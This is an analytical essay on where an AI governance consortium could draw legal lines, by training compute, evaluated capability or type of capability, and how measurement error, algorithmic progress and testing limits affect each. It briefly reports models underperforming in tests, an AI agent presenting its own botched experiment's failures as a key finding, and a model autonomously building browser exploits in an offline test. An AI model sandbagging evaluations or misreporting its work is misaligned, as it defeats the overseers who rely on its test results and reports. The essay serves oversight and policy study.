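There are reasons to doubt this result. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while current models have hundreds of billions, and Epoch AI calls the extrapolation across five orders of magnitude "heroic". *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for changes in the steepness of the curves and found them negligible. Models have also improved lately without much growth in training compute, and Epoch AI thinks better data explains this more naturally than scale does.

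A fixed line would hold outsiders to the same training compute over time, so the most relevant check compares models trained with equal compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much as GPT-3 and scores far higher on a broad knowledge test. Epoch AI estimates from this an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year. OpenAI may have trained the newer model partly on larger models' answers, which would inflate the figure, but a fixed line would very likely still erode at least somewhat.

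*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past gains favored large training runs, but also suggests that developers may have found methods that favor large runs because they were scaling up. Developers limited to 10²⁴ FLOP would look for methods that work at that scale. If so, the low a that Gundlach and colleagues imply for small runs reflects how little effort went into improving them.

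The same paper offers an extreme version of scale-dependence as a contrast:

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the available algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed by a line, better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T, and after that they do nothing. A consortium in that world could leave its nominal line alone and wait for erosion to stop. It would be reckless to assume this without evidence from runs at the line.

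### Jumps and accelerations

Progress is also less even than a constant a implies. Gundlach and colleagues describe long periods of small refinements separated by rare changes of architecture. The factor of 77 for the transformer equals about four years of progress at threefold a year, and it came largely from one invention. Earlier estimates for the same transition range from 20 to 60. If a comparable invention appeared while the line was fixed at 10²⁴ FLOP, outside developers would have 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute as soon as they learned to use it, and a yearly review could come months too late.

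The consortium might also fail to anticipate an improvement, because a scale-dependent method can look unimpressive or even harmful in a small experiment and show its value only in a large one. A consortium that works above the line has some advantage here, since it can test outsiders' published ideas at scales they aren't allowed to use.

Ho and colleagues tested whether their capability scale could serve as an alarm. In simulated data, it detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months under realistic conditions, but it also raised false alarms an average of 38 percent of the time when there was no acceleration. The method is accurate enough to prompt a closer look, but much too unreliable to trigger an automatic cut. In real data, it found that the pace nearly doubled from about April 2024, a few months before the first reasoning models came out.

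AI could make jumps more frequent by doing the research itself. Epoch AI explains the debate in terms of r, the returns to research. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ. If r is above 1 and AI does the research, improvements lead to still faster improvements. Published estimates of r fall both above and below 1. Epoch AI thinks these estimates are biased downward because most assume efficiency grows only threefold a year, and biased upward because they credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. It leans toward expecting no runaway acceleration, but still gives roughly a 15 percent chance of five orders of magnitude of progress in a year once AI research is automated. In that case, a line at 10²⁴ FLOP would permit 10²⁹ FLOP of effective compute a year later.

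A compute line does little to stop outside developers from automating their research, because they don't need to train anything above the line to do it. The best existing models that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft leaves in use may already be capable researchers. MIRI worries that if this ability spread widely, inspectors would find it harder to verify any restriction on research.

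### Who gains first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects of better methods. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance as its cost falls. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets each developer do more with the same budget. The biggest spender therefore reaches new capabilities first and can stay ahead while others catch up to its earlier level.

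Under a reserved line, the consortium is by law the largest user of compute. Its performance lead over outsiders would survive steady progress in algorithms, and methods that work better at larger scale would widen it. The lead would shrink only where extra performance stops being useful, as happened in handwritten digit recognition once programs passed 99 percent accuracy.

But a lead alone does not protect against an ability that is dangerous in anyone's hands. The risk depends on when outsiders reach it, which under a line fixed at C takes ln(D/C) ÷ ln(a) years, where D is the training compute the ability requires today. An ability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would be available under a fixed 10²⁴ line in about four years if algorithms improve threefold a year, and in two if they improve tenfold. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use the interval to build defenses, such as better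 systems for detecting cyberattacks, but add that some abilities may favor the attacker. A model that is very good at predicting protein structures might still fail to find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model had helped to design.

The access effect also means inspectors have more developers to monitor. When a line is new, only a few companies may be able to afford a run near it. As costs fall, more developers work just under the line, and more could secretly cross it.

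### Restricting research

If the consortium can't keep lowering the nominal line, it can try to lower a. The line might do some of this automatically, since researchers need compute for experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this on 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he estimated the total FLOP used for the experiments in the original publication and the speed of the hardware, then assessed how many of the innovations would have been possible under various caps.

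About half of the 36 algorithmic innovations could still have been developed under either a cap on total operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model, or a limit of eight H100s. Nine took almost no computation to develop, because they were more efficient ways of doing mathematically identical work and nobody had to train a full model to check them. The original transformer experiments took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight chips of the time, so even a very harsh cap would not have prevented the transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues consider the most valuable innovation of all.

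The count understates the compute used because it leaves out failed experiments and the later work of proving a method at scale. But it overstates the compute needed, since researchers with less would have used it more carefully. Barnett also counts each innovation equally, regardless of its value. The compute needed for innovations has been rising, by about 2.5 times a year among those that need a significant amount. If that continues to 2028, the median innovation in that group will take 10²⁴ FLOP, and caps near that level may start to slow research. A reserved line is less restrictive than Barnett's caps because it limits each training run, and an outside developer could do any number of experiments below it.

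So slowing research would take direct restrictions. The MIRI draft bans research that advances toward superintelligence and backs up the ban with its whitelist of approved techniques. The whitelist would cover algorithms that existed before the agreement, and inspectors would flag anything newer in a monitored run. In the formulas, the research ban lowers *a* toward 1, and the whitelist keeps it near 1 inside monitored runs even if somebody breaks the ban.

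The whitelist can't be enforced where there is no monitoring. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute admits it is gambling that illegal research won't make 10²² FLOP, the bottom of the monitored band, enough for a superintelligence. It also admits that hidden clusters remain a problem. Nor can the whitelist undo algorithmic progress made before the treaty takes effect. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, a two-year negotiation would leave the line 100 times looser than its drafters intended.

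Better data may be the bigger gap. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the newer model's methods should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs don't look that different. Epoch AI concludes that most of the improvement probably comes from better data, including text that other models wrote for training. A list of forbidden methods that covered only algorithms would leave much of that improvement unrestricted. But an inspector would find it much harder to decide whether a collection of text is too good than to check whether a training program uses a forbidden architecture. The institute expects its agreement to limit improvements in data only "to some extent".

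A consortium would keep discovering methods above the line, and these could leak. A general ban avoids this problem. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario, guesses that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects if nearly all research were public, 47 percent if researchers worked inside a secure site that they could leave and only approved reports went out, and 14 percent if researchers had to stay on site and couldn't communicate with the outside. These are very rough guesses from people who say they aren't security experts. If the percentages apply to orders of magnitude, a hundredfold improvement inside the consortium would improve covert projects' algorithms by a factor of about 22, 9 or 2, respectively.

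### Steering progress toward compute

The AI 2040 plan accepts that algorithms will leak and tries to stop new ones from appearing. The United States and China would directly limit how fast companies improve their algorithms. The plan's second defense is to publish nearly all research, because a company has less reason to race for a better method when its competitors will see it immediately. This would weaken the incentive but not remove it, since the company could still profit by being the quickest to use the method.

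In the plan, software progress pauses around 2030 and capability grows mainly because companies add more chips. This would suit a compute line well, because if a stays near 1, the nominal line and effective compute move together and a FLOP count means roughly the same thing from year to year. It may also be safer, because developers could get more capability from large models that write out their reasoning in words, instead of smaller ones that reason in internal signals nobody can read.

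In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson objects that Plan A builds up a dangerous overhang, meaning unused resources that allow a sudden jump if the limits fail. By his reading of the scenario, the world's stock of compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would speed up an explosion of AI-driven research about fivefold. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks, and in 2040 it would take less than a day. Regulators would also have created a public collection of methods too dangerous to use, and a government that broke the deal could adopt them all at once. One commenter replied that more compute can't speed up everything, since some experiments take a week to give a result. That makes the one-day figure doubtful, but the overhang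 would still be a problem.

Davidson leans toward the opposite policy, at least at first, of halting chip production and letting capability rise slowly through better software. Regulators would favor methods that depend on scale, which are of little use to a covert project with few chips. He concedes that software leaks in a way that hardware doesn't, and that adding compute is probably the safer way to make models more capable as long as the agreement holds. His choice therefore depends on how likely the agreement is to break.

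A whitelist creates a smaller version of the same overhang. Suppose the consortium freezes the list for four years while some researchers keep improving efficiency threefold a year. The unlisted methods would then make training 81 times as efficient. If the agreement fails, a developer at the 10²⁴ FLOP line could use them to get the equivalent of 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP without buying more chips.

The consortium could reduce some of this overhang by allowing more efficient methods in exchange for a lower compute line. If it allowed a method that tripled efficiency, it would cut the nominal line to a third, so outsiders' effective compute would stay the same and a rule-breaker would have less overhang to exploit. Each trade brings the line closer to training runs too small for inspectors to detect. A line that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP could be cut this way about four times before it reached 10²² FLOP,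 and one that starts at 10²⁷ could be cut ten times.

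## Lines drawn by evaluated capability

A capability line would limit what an outside developer's model can do, however little compute went into it. For example, a treaty could reserve for the consortium any model that succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 16 hours. Better algorithms would not weaken this rule, because an outside developer's model that reached the 16-hour level with a tenth of the usual compute would still be illegal. The consortium therefore would not need to estimate how quickly algorithms become more efficient.

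The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ideally have based its proposed limits on capability, but it worries that developers would cross such a line by accident. Exceeding a FLOP limit takes a decision to run more chips or run them for longer, whereas a developer can exceed a capability limit in a training run that goes exactly as planned. Some abilities appear abruptly as models grow, and a better mix of data or a new round of post-training can also produce sudden gains. Nobody knows whether a model has crossed the line until someone tests it. By then the weights exist and a thief can copy them, and the institute warns that a dangerous AI may be impossible to contain.

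A capability line therefore needs tests before and during training as well as after it. A workable order would be:

1. Before training, the developer forecasts the model's score from smaller runs, and inspectors decide whether the forecast leaves enough room below the line.
2. During training, testers examine saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, and halt the run if the scores get too close.
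3. After post-training, testers carry out a full evaluation, with tools and plenty of inference compute.
4. The treaty's governing body decides whether the developer keeps the model or the consortium takes it over.

Planned training compute could determine which runs have to go through all this.

### Forecasting a run

Scaling laws already give developers a fairly good forecast of a planned model's error in predicting unseen text, by extending the curve from several small training runs. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out that the predicted error is not meaningful by itself. Someone has to link it to a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) and then show that the benchmark reflects what the model can do in real use. The curve also holds only while algorithms and data stay the same.

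A developer planning a single run can hold algorithms and data fixed, so its forecast should be better than one for the whole field. The institute thinks reliable predictions might become possible if an agreement had actually stopped progress on both. A whitelist of approved methods would then also make a capability line easier to administer.

Forecasts of AI capabilities have often been too low. In January 2026, the best model succeeded half the time on software tasks of about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks, a new model reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a bigger miss, on tasks that models must do without writing out their reasoning. The researchers had previously estimated that models would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade,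 but GPT-6 Astra was probably already between 15 and 40 minutes in September 2026.

Inspectors could still use forecasts to clear runs expected to fall far below the line. If the line is at 16 hours and a developer expects a one-hour model, the model would stay below the line even if the forecast were too low by a factor of ten. If the developer expects an eight-hour model, the run should take place in a secured facility from the start, because nobody can be confident which side of the line the model will end up on.

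### Testing checkpoints

A model can overshoot the line by as much as it improves between tests, so the timing of the tests matters. A full measurement by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, takes at least one to two weeks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, testers first try the model on a small set of practice tasks and choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. They then run it six times on every task in a larger set, and people check suspicious successes for cheating. If a three-month training run continued during that time, the developer would use another 8 to 15 percent of the planned compute before the result arrived.

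Post-training is a bigger problem than the delay. A checkpoint from the first training run has not yet learned to follow instructions or use tools well, so it can score far below the finished model. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, gained most of its skill at competition mathematics during reasoning training. Testers would have to give each checkpoint a short round of post-training before measuring it. The consortium could also require separate approval before the main post-training begins, when the model is probably still below the line and the developer can stop there.

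### METR's task lengths

METR's scale is the best known of those that a treaty could use. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to a model's results on the same tasks, roughly of this form:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, and β is how sharply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the model's working time, which is usually much shorter.

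Cotra puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. It has since added much longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

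Time-horizon measurements are weakest for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set to 228 in January, 31 of the tasks were eight hours or longer, but it had measured human times for only five of those and the rest were estimates. The results also depend more on the choice of statistical method as models approach the top of the scale. In March, METR (2026) fixed a modeling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent but changed earlier models' horizons less.

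Multiplying task length by the same factor can also add very different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve relating the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI, and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for AI developers than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A consortium that raised its line tenfold each time would be allowing capability increases of very different sizes.

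### One model against a 16-hour line

Suppose that the line is at 16 hours and Opus 4.6 comes up for a decision. Its estimated horizon is about 12 hours, which looks legal. But Cotra gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is lopsided, so the upper side needs its own calculation. If the errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the standard error on that side is

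ln(66/12) ÷ 1.96 ≈ 0.87.

To declare the model below the line with 95 percent confidence, its one-sided upper bound must be below 16 hours. The bound is

12 × e^(1.645 × 0.87) ≈ 50 hours.

The model fails by a wide margin. If the estimate is read as a probability, there is only about a 63 percent chance that the true horizon is under 16 hours. The consortium could not prove that the model had crossed the line either, because the same calculation gives a lower bound of about 6 hours. If the line were anywhere between 6 and 50 hours, neither party could prove its case.

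Opus 4.5 would have passed. METR put its upper bound at 2.3 times the estimate, or a little under 12 hours.

Better testing could shrink the statistical error. If that error falls with the square root of the number of tasks, testers would need about 25 times as many long tasks to bring the bound for Opus 4.6 down to 16 hours. That is nearly 800 tasks of at least eight hours each. Timing one expert on each would take at least three person-years of work, which an international body could afford.

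It could not fix the systematic errors as easily. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for the humans' failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Opus 4.6 would then be at 15.4 to 17.6 hours, so this adjustment alone could put the estimate on either side of the line. If the human times were systematically off by as much as people usually differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

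The standard of proof also changes where the line effectively is. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that the original chart showed horizons doubling every four months. Going from 12 to 50 hours takes just over two doublings. If developers had to prove their models were legal despite this much measurement error, the rule would hold them about eight months behind the treaty's stated limit.

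### Epoch AI's capabilities index

Epoch AI's broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combined 41 benchmarks as of mid-2026. Epoch AI works out which benchmarks are harder by comparing the results of models that have taken several of them, and a model scores higher if it does well on the harder ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169.

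Epoch AI can now also calculate the probability that one model is more capable than another. GPT-6 Astra has a 72 percent probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99 percent probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. If the reserved line were "as capable as GPT-6 Astra", testers could declare Fable 5.1 below it with more than 95 percent confidence, but not Opus 5.5. The index distinguishes Astra from Fable 5.1 despite a gap of only about three points, so it separates today's leading models much better than METR's old task set did.

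A reference model may also be a better legal standard than a number, because an unchanged model's score can change. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, an earlier analysis by Lee, gave Astra a score of 166, three points less than in November. Epoch AI reported a trend of 14 points a year for reasoning models, so three points is about eleven weeks of progress. A developer whose model scored just under a line of 168 could end up over it without changing the model. If the treaty named a reference model and the consortium kept a copy, testers could give old and new models the same tests.

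Another drawback of the index is that two models with the same overall score can differ in the one ability that worries governments. Lee calculated separate scores for Astra of 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 was ahead with 167. The gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the best closed ones also varies by subject. Epoch AI put it at four months on the overall index, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported six to seven months in cybersecurity.

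### Tests of particular dangers

Testers can instead check directly whether a model can do a specific harmful task. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. Developers often publish a security fix before users install it, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. In an offline test environment, GLM 5.3 did this for six recent versions of Firefox. With no human help, it built webpages that could read files from a visitor's computer, at a cost of about $1,000 per version.

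A success like this settles the matter. A failure is much weaker evidence, and GLM 5.3 did fail against Chrome, which Bogaart and colleagues say better prompting or a stronger model might change. If a model fails n independent attempts in a row, the highest success rate that fits the result at 95 percent confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model fails all six attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 39 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, testers would need about 300 straight failures. At $1,000 an attempt, this would cost $300,000 for one type of attack and one way of prompting.

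Models have already crossed thresholds of this type. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to find flaws in real software and chain them into attacks by itself, which put it over the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity before release. *OpenAI's Astra crosses a critical cyber line* (Linford, 2026) describes how OpenAI then limited the strongest version to chosen partners. If there had been a reserved line at that level, OpenAI would have lost the model from its largest training run.

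Anthropic meets its threshold for research acceleration when AI progress runs twice as fast as it did before AI contributed much and automation plausibly explains the difference. METR investigated in October 2026 and estimated a twofold speedup, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from METR's report that it already has. The estimate is compatible with both positions because its interval extends to either side of the threshold. The public can't settle the question, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

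### How scales wear out

Benchmarks stop being useful when models get nearly everything right, and this can happen fast. When Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest set of problems in Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the revised version, as Latent Space reported, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the same model scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability.

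Suppose a consortium had set its line at 20 percent on Tier 4 in July 2025 and planned to raise it by 20 points each summer. The schedule would have lasted until 2029, but a model scored 97.6 percent, near the top of the scale, 14 months after the start. The line would still have worked, since that score is clearly above the 40 percent line then in force. But the consortium could no longer have told a slightly better model from a vastly better one, so the later increments would have served no purpose.

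Mistakes in the tests make the top of a scale unreliable even earlier. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used benchmark, and found that the official answer was wrong or physically impossible for 16 of them. A perfect physicist would score about 84 percent on that set. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October, verified one, found three flawed and lacked enough information to judge the other four.

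A scale that combines many tests, as the ECI does, can stay useful after individual tests become too easy, provided that somebody keeps writing harder ones. The consortium would have to keep most of the tests secret, because developers sometimes train models to do well on a known benchmark.

### Best scores and dependable work

A high score also doesn't mean that a model will do the work reliably. Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own office and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met that standard. The two strongest were roughly tied on the ECI, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 percent on these tasks and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a failure from the previous round. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment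 on other models and gave them too little room to respond, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the lengths of tasks that models complete with 80 percent success. The benchmark-based lengths are 33 times those from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times those from Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam converted ECI scores into task lengths to get the benchmark figures, but METR also finds that models do worse on messier tasks.

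The kind of performance that should count depends on the danger. A long unsupervised project requires reliability, since a model that gets each of 100 steps right 99 percent of the time completes all of them only 37 percent of the time. A hacker, however, can check whether an attack worked and try again. With a 10 percent chance of success per attempt, 20 independent attempts produce at least one success 88 percent of the time. Real attempts are less independent, so retrying helps less. On tasks near its time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so retrying would have raised its success rate from about half to about two thirds. Even so, a line against misuse should be based on the best result in many tries, and a model's failures at office work are little evidence that it belongs below that line.

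### Elicitation and later improvement

Every score depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, and it can be hard to separate a model's ability from its setup. The Remote Labor Index, for example, measures how often AI can complete freelance projects to a paying client's standard. The best system completed 2.5 percent of projects when the index began. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5 in 2026, but the testers had also improved the scaffold around the model, so the newer model doesn't account for all of the increase.

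A developer who wants to keep a model benefits if testing fails to bring out its full capability, so outside testers should run the final evaluation. They would need permission to fine-tune the model, connect it to good tools and use a lot of inference compute. Models may also perform below their real ability in tests, and testers can't always tell.

Even excellent testers have only weeks to test a model, and users will spend years finding better prompts, building better tools and training the model further. The consortium could retest a model that runs on a company's servers and order the company to withdraw it if it has crossed the line. But it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so open-weight models should need a larger safety margin before release.

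### Deciding where the model belongs

These allowances can go into one rule. Let S be the measured score, e the factor for measurement error, u the factor by which users might improve the model, and L the line. The developer may keep the model if

S × e × u < L.

S must be below about 3.5 hours, which is the 16-hour line divided by the error factor of 2.3 from Opus 4.5 and then by 2, a guess at how much users could multiply a model's horizon. This last factor is the least certain of these numbers, and it should be higher for open-weight models.

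The rule puts the burden of proof on the developer. Some AI companies already reason this way about biological and chemical weapons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute notes that they have begun saying they can't rule out that their models would substantially help a novice. If the consortium had to prove danger instead, Opus 4.6 would stay outside the reserved category under any line above 6 hours, even though its true time horizon might be 50 hours.

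But a strict rule takes many harmless models away from their developers. At the institute's estimate of about $1 million for 10²⁴ FLOP, a 10²⁶ FLOP run would cost about $100 million, and an unexpected failure on the final test could wipe out the whole investment. Developers would respond by stopping well short of the line or by looking for lenient testers. The consortium could reduce the loss by paying for models it takes over, or by letting the developer keep an earlier checkpoint that passes. If a model's results are too close to the line to judge, it could stay sealed in a secured facility while testers gather more data. The developer would have to surrender or destroy every other copy of a model that failed, and inspectors would have to confirm that none remained.

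## Lines drawn by type of capability, alone or with a compute limit

A consortium could reserve the few abilities that cause most of the dangers governments worry about, rather than reduce each model to one number with a FLOP limit or a general capability score. Outside developers could then build a model of any size for translation, weather forecasting or drug design, as long as it could not, for example, do AI research by itself. Such a line works only if inspectors can tell whether a model has the reserved ability and developers can build a strong model without it.

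Four published drafts contain rules of this kind. Only Forethought's sets up a consortium, but a treaty could borrow rules from the others.

### Automating AI research

Forethought proposes a consortium called Intelsat for AGI, named after the international organization that ran early communications satellites. Member countries could train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP if the consortium approved the run and could verify that training would not give the model "the capability to meaningfully automate AI R&D". A consortium would want to reserve this capability first, because a model that does AI research can help its owner develop the others.

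The clause is listed among members' obligations, but non-members remain in good standing as long as they haven't trained a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission. Nobody checks for the ability in models trained below that figure, and better algorithms would widen this gap.

The word "meaningfully" in Forethought's clause is a harder problem. The *Technical primer* published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026 uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research work to AI systems, and "recursive self-improvement" for full automation, where no human needs to intervene. Forethought's clause starts to apply somewhere between the two, and a regulator would have to decide where.

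The choice between a 5 percent and a 20 percent cutoff might matter less than it seems, because companies are moving through that range quickly. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that AI did 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent five months earlier. If the share followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve between those figures, it passed 5 percent after a little over two months and 20 percent after four and a half. A regulator who chose the 20 percent cutoff would therefore have allowed about two more months of progress.

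Both that share and the twofold speedup in Anthropic's own policy describe a whole company, so they depend on its staff, chips and way of organizing research as well as on the model. A regulator judging one model needs a test that holds the other inputs fixed. The regulator could give two groups of researchers the same problems and chips, let only one group use the model, and compare how long they take. If the group with the model finishes in 10 days and the other in 20, the model doubles the pace on those problems. This result would be uncertain too, and testers who chose short, well-defined problems would probably overstate the effect on real research.

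### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Anthony Aguirre's scheme starts from the idea that the worst risks come from systems that combine three properties. He set it out in a long essay for the Future of Life Institute in 2025, mainly in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. The definitions are in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*:

- A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify.
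- Strong generality means a wide range of uses, including tasks that nobody specifically trained the system for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, whereas the protein program AlphaFold doesn't.
- Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold qualifies here and GPT-4 doesn't.

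The number of strong properties determines the rules, with a compute cap on top.

| Tier | Systems in it | Rules before training | Rules before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Strong in none of the three | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | Depend on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, a kill switch and other controls |
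| RT-4 | Above 10²⁷ FLOP of training or 10²⁰ FLOP/s of running | Ban until an international agreement lifts the cap | The same ban |

(A safety case is a developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough.)

Aguirre would leave much of the classifying to the developer. Anyone who builds or operates a system strong in all three properties would be liable for any harm it causes, even if they weren't at fault. A developer could avoid that liability by showing an approved agency or auditor that the system is weak, narrow or passive, or that it can be controlled. A developer could also rely on compute alone, if the system stayed at or below a tenth of each cap.

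Autonomy is the hardest property for a regulator to rule out, because a model that only answers questions stops being passive once someone connects it to tools and lets it plan its own steps. Aguirre's definition covers this case by requiring a passive system to remain passive "even under modest modification". The regulator would therefore have to try modifying the system, with the usual risk that testers miss something users later find.

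Most of today's leading models probably belong in RT-3. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has a wide range of uses and completes about half of software tasks that take an expert 12 hours. A consortium that reserved everything in RT-3 would take over the AI industry's main products. Aguirre instead proposes licensing RT-3 systems and banning only those above the cap.

Ordinary compute lines leave out inference, a weakness that the cap on running speed addresses. The cap, 10²⁰ FLOP/s, is about what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed. It applies to one system of connected models and software, so a chatbot answering millions of people separately should not reach it, but a very large team of AI agents working together could.

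Aguirre's way of counting also limits how long a large system can work alone. The chapter applies the figure of 10²⁷ FLOP to all the computation behind any output, including training. The count goes back through every computation that could have changed the output and stops where a person has significantly changed the input. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and runs it at the maximum speed. It has 10²⁶ FLOP left, which it uses up after

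10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds,

or about twelve days. A person would then have to intervene. On 1,000 H100s the same model could continue for three years, so the rule matters only for very large systems. It also depends on how much a person must change to restart the count, since a developer could hire someone to make small edits.

### Exemptions by use

The MIRI draft instead starts with a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and its technical body may exempt uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous advances while letting people keep the safe applications they already have.

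An exemption for a particular use is easy to write, but it describes what the developer intends, so inspectors would have to establish what else the model can do. Under the draft, they first determine whether a facility's chips are running existing models or training new ones, which should at least reveal an undeclared training run. They would then have to compare the code and data with the application and test the finished model on tasks outside its exempt use.

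A self-driving system should be fairly simple to check because it learns from cameras and other sensors, and its output is steering and braking. Aguirre counts self-driving cars as strong in autonomy but not in generality. If such a system could write software, inspectors would know something was wrong.

"Medical technology" covers a much wider range of systems. A program that finds tumors in scans is as narrow as a self-driving system, but a chatbot that advises doctors needs to read, reason and hold a conversation. A developer would probably build it from a general language model, which keeps most of its other abilities after further training on medical texts. An exemption for all medical technology would let that developer train a frontier model by presenting it as a medical product. The exemption would be safer if it named the permitted kinds of training data and output instead of the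 industry.

A narrow model may still be dangerous in its own field. A program that designs drugs has to predict which molecules are toxic, and somebody could use the same predictions to look for poisons. Each exempt project would therefore need a test for dangers in its own field, and a separate FLOP cap to limit the damage if inspectors misjudged it.

### The traits in the US bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, defines what it bans by a list of traits. It exempts no developer, and it is unlikely to pass Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). A treaty could use a similar list to define what is reserved for the consortium.

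Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article opposing Sanders's bill, quotes its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics and would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of them. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns hacking into computers.

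The separate ban on superintelligence is also broad. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This definition covers what most researchers call AGI.

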